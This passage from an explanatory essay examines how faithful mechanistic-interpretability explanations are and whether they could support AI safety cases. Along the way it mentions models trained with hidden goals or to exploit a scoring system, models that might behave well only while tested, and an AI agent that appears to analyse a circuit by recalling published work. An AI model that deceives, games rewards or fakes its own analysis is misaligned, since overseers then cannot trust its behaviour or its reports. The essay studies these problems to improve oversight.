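An explanation that recovers a high share of a model's performance may still be missing parts. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. An explanation without these backup heads could look faithful until something disturbed the main ones. The researchers therefore switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the full model to check whether the two still behaved alike.

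The 26 heads can be switched off in about 67 million combinations, too many to test. Tests of random combinations found no large differences between the circuit and the full model, but a deliberate search found some combinations where the difference was 87 per cent of the model's original preference. (The match with the recovered share is a coincidence.) A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the full model's overall performance more closely than the 26-head circuit did, so ranking the circuits by recovered share would have favoured the less complete explanation.

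The 87 per cent also depends on how researchers switch off parts of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the circuit in several reasonable ways. Cutting the connections between heads, instead of replacing whole heads, raised the typical score above 100 per cent. Other choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Even with the original method, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An average can hide such mismatches, because a circuit that recovers 150 per cent of the preference on one sentence and 24 per cent on another also averages 87 per cent.

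### What a longer explanation adds

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for explaining a model's answer to one prompt at a time. The researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts such as Texas. Software draws an attribution graph, which shows how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the readable network failed to reproduce. Researchers group and label the features, then test the resulting account on the original model, as in the earlier example of replacing Texas with California.

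Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the software removes the least influential parts. The table shows the effect for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The second column shows roughly what share of the important influences the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept | Share accounted for | Possible pairs of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 58% | 351 |
| 55 (the default) | 70% | 1,485 |
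| 137 | 83% | 9,316 |
| 236 | 87% | 27,730 |

Going from 137 nodes to 236 adds four percentage points and triples the number of pairs that might interact. Nobody knows how often the labels are wrong. If one in a hundred were wrong and a reader noticed 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the survival formula would give a 20 per cent chance that at least one wrong label went unnoticed among 55 nodes, and a 61 per cent chance among 236.

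In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An experienced researcher can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests.

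The failures matter for safety. When the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it had drawn on text following "(B)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the method doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

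Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are zero. In one model, a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections is enough to decide whether to end a piece of text in a Python program with a single or a double quotation mark. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a similar model, in which an 11-neuron circuit keeps 95 per cent of the probability that the model gives to the word "eat". But without those neurons, the model still gives "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so something else contributes too.

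People can learn something useful from circuits this small. One OpenAI circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would weaken the count and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. But it took about a day to understand each of three circuits that the researchers had chosen because they seemed simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

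In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrains an existing model so that one behaviour uses fewer connections. Each round removes the least important connections and adjusts the model to keep its outputs close to the original's. If performance falls too far, the software undoes the cut. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by the strongest standard method.

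Smaller circuits also allow more thorough tests. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and software can try them all. With 400 connections, the number of subsets has 121 digits, which is too many to test. Exhaustive tests of 19 small circuits showed that 11 contained nothing unnecessary. But these circuits belong to the retrained model, and the circuit for the Mary and John task was only part of the mechanism Wang and colleagues had described. An organisation could use the retrained model, but it would need to condense and check every behaviour that mattered.

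Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied larger models, with three to four billion weights. These models can label a new sentence after seeing a dozen examples in which pleasant sentences are labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Heads in the middle of the network record, at each label, the kind of sentence it followed. Later heads, called readers, match the new sentence against these records and copy the right label. The readers work properly only after some label has appeared twice. Another group of heads, called brakes, makes the model less likely to choose the most recent label.

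One of the models, Qwen3-4B, has 1,152 heads. With only 79 of them active at the point where it answers, the model kept about 60 per cent of its preference for the right label. With 189 active, the preference was stronger than in the complete model, because many of the omitted heads reduce it. An explanation that outperforms the model doesn't match it perfectly either. No single reader or brake was essential, so a list of a few important heads wouldn't be an adequate summary.

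| Explanation | Behaviour | Size | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing between two names | 26 heads | 87% |
| Gao and colleagues | Closing a quotation in code | 12 nodes | Nearly all |
| *Sparse Transformer* | Predicting one word | 11 neurons | 95% |
| Gao and Gao, smaller circuit | Choosing between two labels | 79 heads | About 60% |
| Gao and Gao, larger circuit | The same | 189 heads | Over 100% |

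The sizes of the two diagrams aren't directly comparable. Each head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights, so a diagram of 26 heads summarises about five million numbers, while the OpenAI diagram shows individual connections. The OpenAI explanation is therefore shorter and more detailed, but it describes a much simpler behaviour.

### Proofs that measure an explanation

A proof can cover every case, while experiments test an explanation only on the cases researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the proof approach on tiny networks that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Roughly, the networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy whichever number they attend to most.

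*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as building a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The calculation assumes the worst possible behavior for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. A more faithful explanation leaves less room for worst-case behavior, so a calculation of the same length guarantees a higher accuracy.

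| How much of the explanation the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it tries every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Part of it | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Nearly all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were right 99.9 per cent of the time, so the lower guarantees come from what the shorter proofs leave out. Some further simplifications reduced the guarantee to 28 per cent, and others reduced it to almost nothing.

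The main difficulty was small errors with no apparent pattern. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate one important part of the network as a whole. When they approximated its components separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that why such errors don't build up in a real network often has no short explanation, which would limit how far this method can scale.

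Even with the 95.3 per cent guarantee, the network could be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. This might be acceptable if only average performance matters, but not if one wrong output could cause a disaster.

### Who has checked these explanations?

Most checks on explanations of a network's internals come from the people who produced them. Miller and colleagues' retest of the Mary and John circuit is a useful exception, and it made the original score look much less certain. Gao and Gao found a serious mistake in their own work that nobody could have found by reading only the finished explanation. In one test, they had mixed prompts that used different pairs of labels, which changed some results by almost as much as the entire preference they were trying to explain.

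There seems to be no published experiment that measures how many planted errors people find in a circuit explanation, or how well people other than its authors can predict a network's behaviour from one. The nearest thing is an auditing exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as study the internals, so the exercise doesn't show how much the internals helped. It also doesn't show whether people can tell a sound explanation from a flawed one.

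Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers sometimes have a language model take a person's place, reading an explanation and predicting another system's decisions. Poché and colleagues tested this with programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. They balanced the tests so that the program was wrong on half of the texts, so a language model that always gave the correct category would score 50 per cent. Given only the task and the category names, with no explanation, language models scored above 70 per cent on several sets of texts, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the program.

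Explanations usually raised these scores only slightly. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a method that linked dentists with words such as "teeth" scored the same as one that mainly treated words such as "professor" as evidence against "dentist". A high score is weak evidence that the reader learned anything from an explanation, though the stand-ins may still have used the explanations, which helped more when the categories were easy to confuse.

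Hiding the category names created a different problem, because the stand-ins then had to work out what "Class 1" meant. The highest scores went to a deliberately useless explanation that revealed only that. These tests didn't involve circuits, but tests of circuit explanations could fail in the same ways.

AI systems can also write the explanations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents 84 partly artificial circuits with known workings. The agents produced useful explanations, though no underlying model did best throughout. Artificial circuits help here because an agent could recall a published explanation of a famous real circuit and appear to have analysed the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and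 John circuit by referring to published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

### The premises of a safety case

Suppose a bank wants a language model to advise its customers and claims that the model won't mislead them about fees. An argument from the model's internals would need at least three premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to how the model produces its advice.
2. It covers every situation and every part of the model that could lead to misleading advice.
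3. Competent people have checked the first two premises.

The mechanism described must also be harmless, which the bank would have to argue separately.

Human limits weaken the first premise least, because software can switch off parts of a large network and measure the result. People still have to choose the test and judge whether the labels fit. Lindsey and colleagues mention a feature they grouped under "Texas" that responds mainly to law and government in Texas. The mismatch between label and feature doesn't matter when the question is about the state capital, but it might matter for other questions, and a reader who sees only the label can't know about it.

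The second premise is harder to check because the overseer has to find omissions, which people often missed even in short reasoning traces. In the circuit that closes quotations, four of the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation uses nine. The other 32 may be harmless, but the explanation doesn't cover what they do.

An explanation may also fail to cover inputs it wasn't tested on. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, but a bank's customers could ask about fees in many more ways. Gao and colleagues suggest explaining a model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those related to deception, and using the result in a safety case. This would make the explanation shorter, but the organisation would have to show that the set included every situation in which deception might occur.

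The third premise depends on how much people can check. To predict how strongly Gao and Gao's model will favour a label, a reader has to consider the kind of sentence, the labels that followed that kind earlier, whether any label has appeared twice, and which label came last. If all four interact, they are about as many conditions as trained people could handle in the experiments with bar graphs. The reader could write the steps down and take them one at a time, but this model only chooses between "foo" and "bar", and advice about fees would presumably involve far more conditions.

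### Why absence is harder to show

A few experiments can support the claim that a particular part of the model retrieves the fee. Researchers can alter that part and see whether the stated fee changes as predicted. But the claim that nothing in the model would ever hide a fee covers every part, every combination of parts and every possible conversation. One counterexample would refute it, while successful experiments would establish it only if they covered all those possibilities.

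Lindsey and colleagues found suspicious features in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. Features related to those flaws were active whenever the model was talking to a user. But the researchers already knew about the model's hidden goal. They warn that if their method finds no problem in a model, this is only "a very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous.

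A rough calculation agrees with them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time, and that the method never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still 7.7 per cent. If the method revealed nine out of ten such mechanisms, the chance would fall to 1.1 per cent. (The quarter is borrowed from the share of prompts that gave insight, which may not be the share of dangers the method would find.)

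Looking at more prompts helps little if the mechanism is rarely active, for the same reason that random spot checks seldom find a single bad step. The mechanism might also work by suppressing something, such as a feature that would normally lead the model to mention the fee. By default, attribution graphs show only active features, so researchers would have to suspect that a particular feature was missing before they could look for it.

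### How much weight should interpretability carry?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants interpretability to become a main support for safety arguments. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies such as deception, and said that Anthropic hoped to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Interpretability is attractive because a model might behave well during tests in order to pass them, and examining its internals could reveal this.

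The warning from Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Amodei's company, is a good reason not to give interpretability that role yet. Amodei could reply that he was describing a goal, not the methods of 2025. Circuits have since become more detailed, and Gao and Gao traced similar mechanisms in three models. But their explanation of a choice between two labels needed dozens of heads, and the circuits described here don't come close to covering all the ways a model might deceive someone.

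Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI and should be one support among several. He doesn't expect behavioural tests to be reliable enough alone either. Suppose those tests miss 40 per cent of dangerous models and an examination of the internals misses 75 per cent. If the misses are independent, using both would reduce the share missed to 30 per cent, so the examination would be useful even though it misses most dangerous models on its own.

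The two methods may not miss dangers independently, since people who never thought of a danger won't look for it with either one. An organisation might also treat a lot of weak evidence as if it were strong, as the people responsible for the Nimrod did with its record of successful flights. Still, a model that hides its intentions in conversation doesn't necessarily hide them from someone measuring its internals, so the two methods could miss quite different dangers. Nanda's position fits the present evidence best, provided that the safety case states how much each method would probably miss.

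Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that AI models resemble other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, which people can't understand by tracing every small part. In their view, any account short enough for a person to grasp would leave out too much. They prefer to study and control broader patterns in a network's internal activity, such as those associated with honesty.

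The attribution graphs support part of this argument, since even 236 nodes didn't fully account for one acronym. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. But this objection applies to explaining a whole model. A partial explanation can still expose a fault, as the explanation of nested brackets did. Lindsey and colleagues say that broader methods work best once researchers know what to look for, and that learning this is often the harder part. The two approaches could therefore complement each other.

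Machine-checked explanations might avoid the limits on human reading. Software could check a proof of any length about a network, leaving people to confirm that it proves the right statement, as with proofs in Lean. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues circuits with provable guarantees, including guarantees that they contain no unnecessary parts. Such a guarantee has to be precise, because a circuit may stop working when any single part is removed yet still work when several are removed together. Testing the parts one by one therefore doesn't show that the circuit is as small as possible.

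For now, this approach faces two problems. First, the guarantees from compact proofs weaken quickly even on tiny networks, although Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for likely behaviour instead of the worst case. Second, it is unclear what to prove, because the bank's safety case is about "misleading" and nobody has a precise definition of that word. The bank could precisely require every answer about an account to include the correct fee, but ordinary software could check that before the customer saw the answer, without any explanation of the network.
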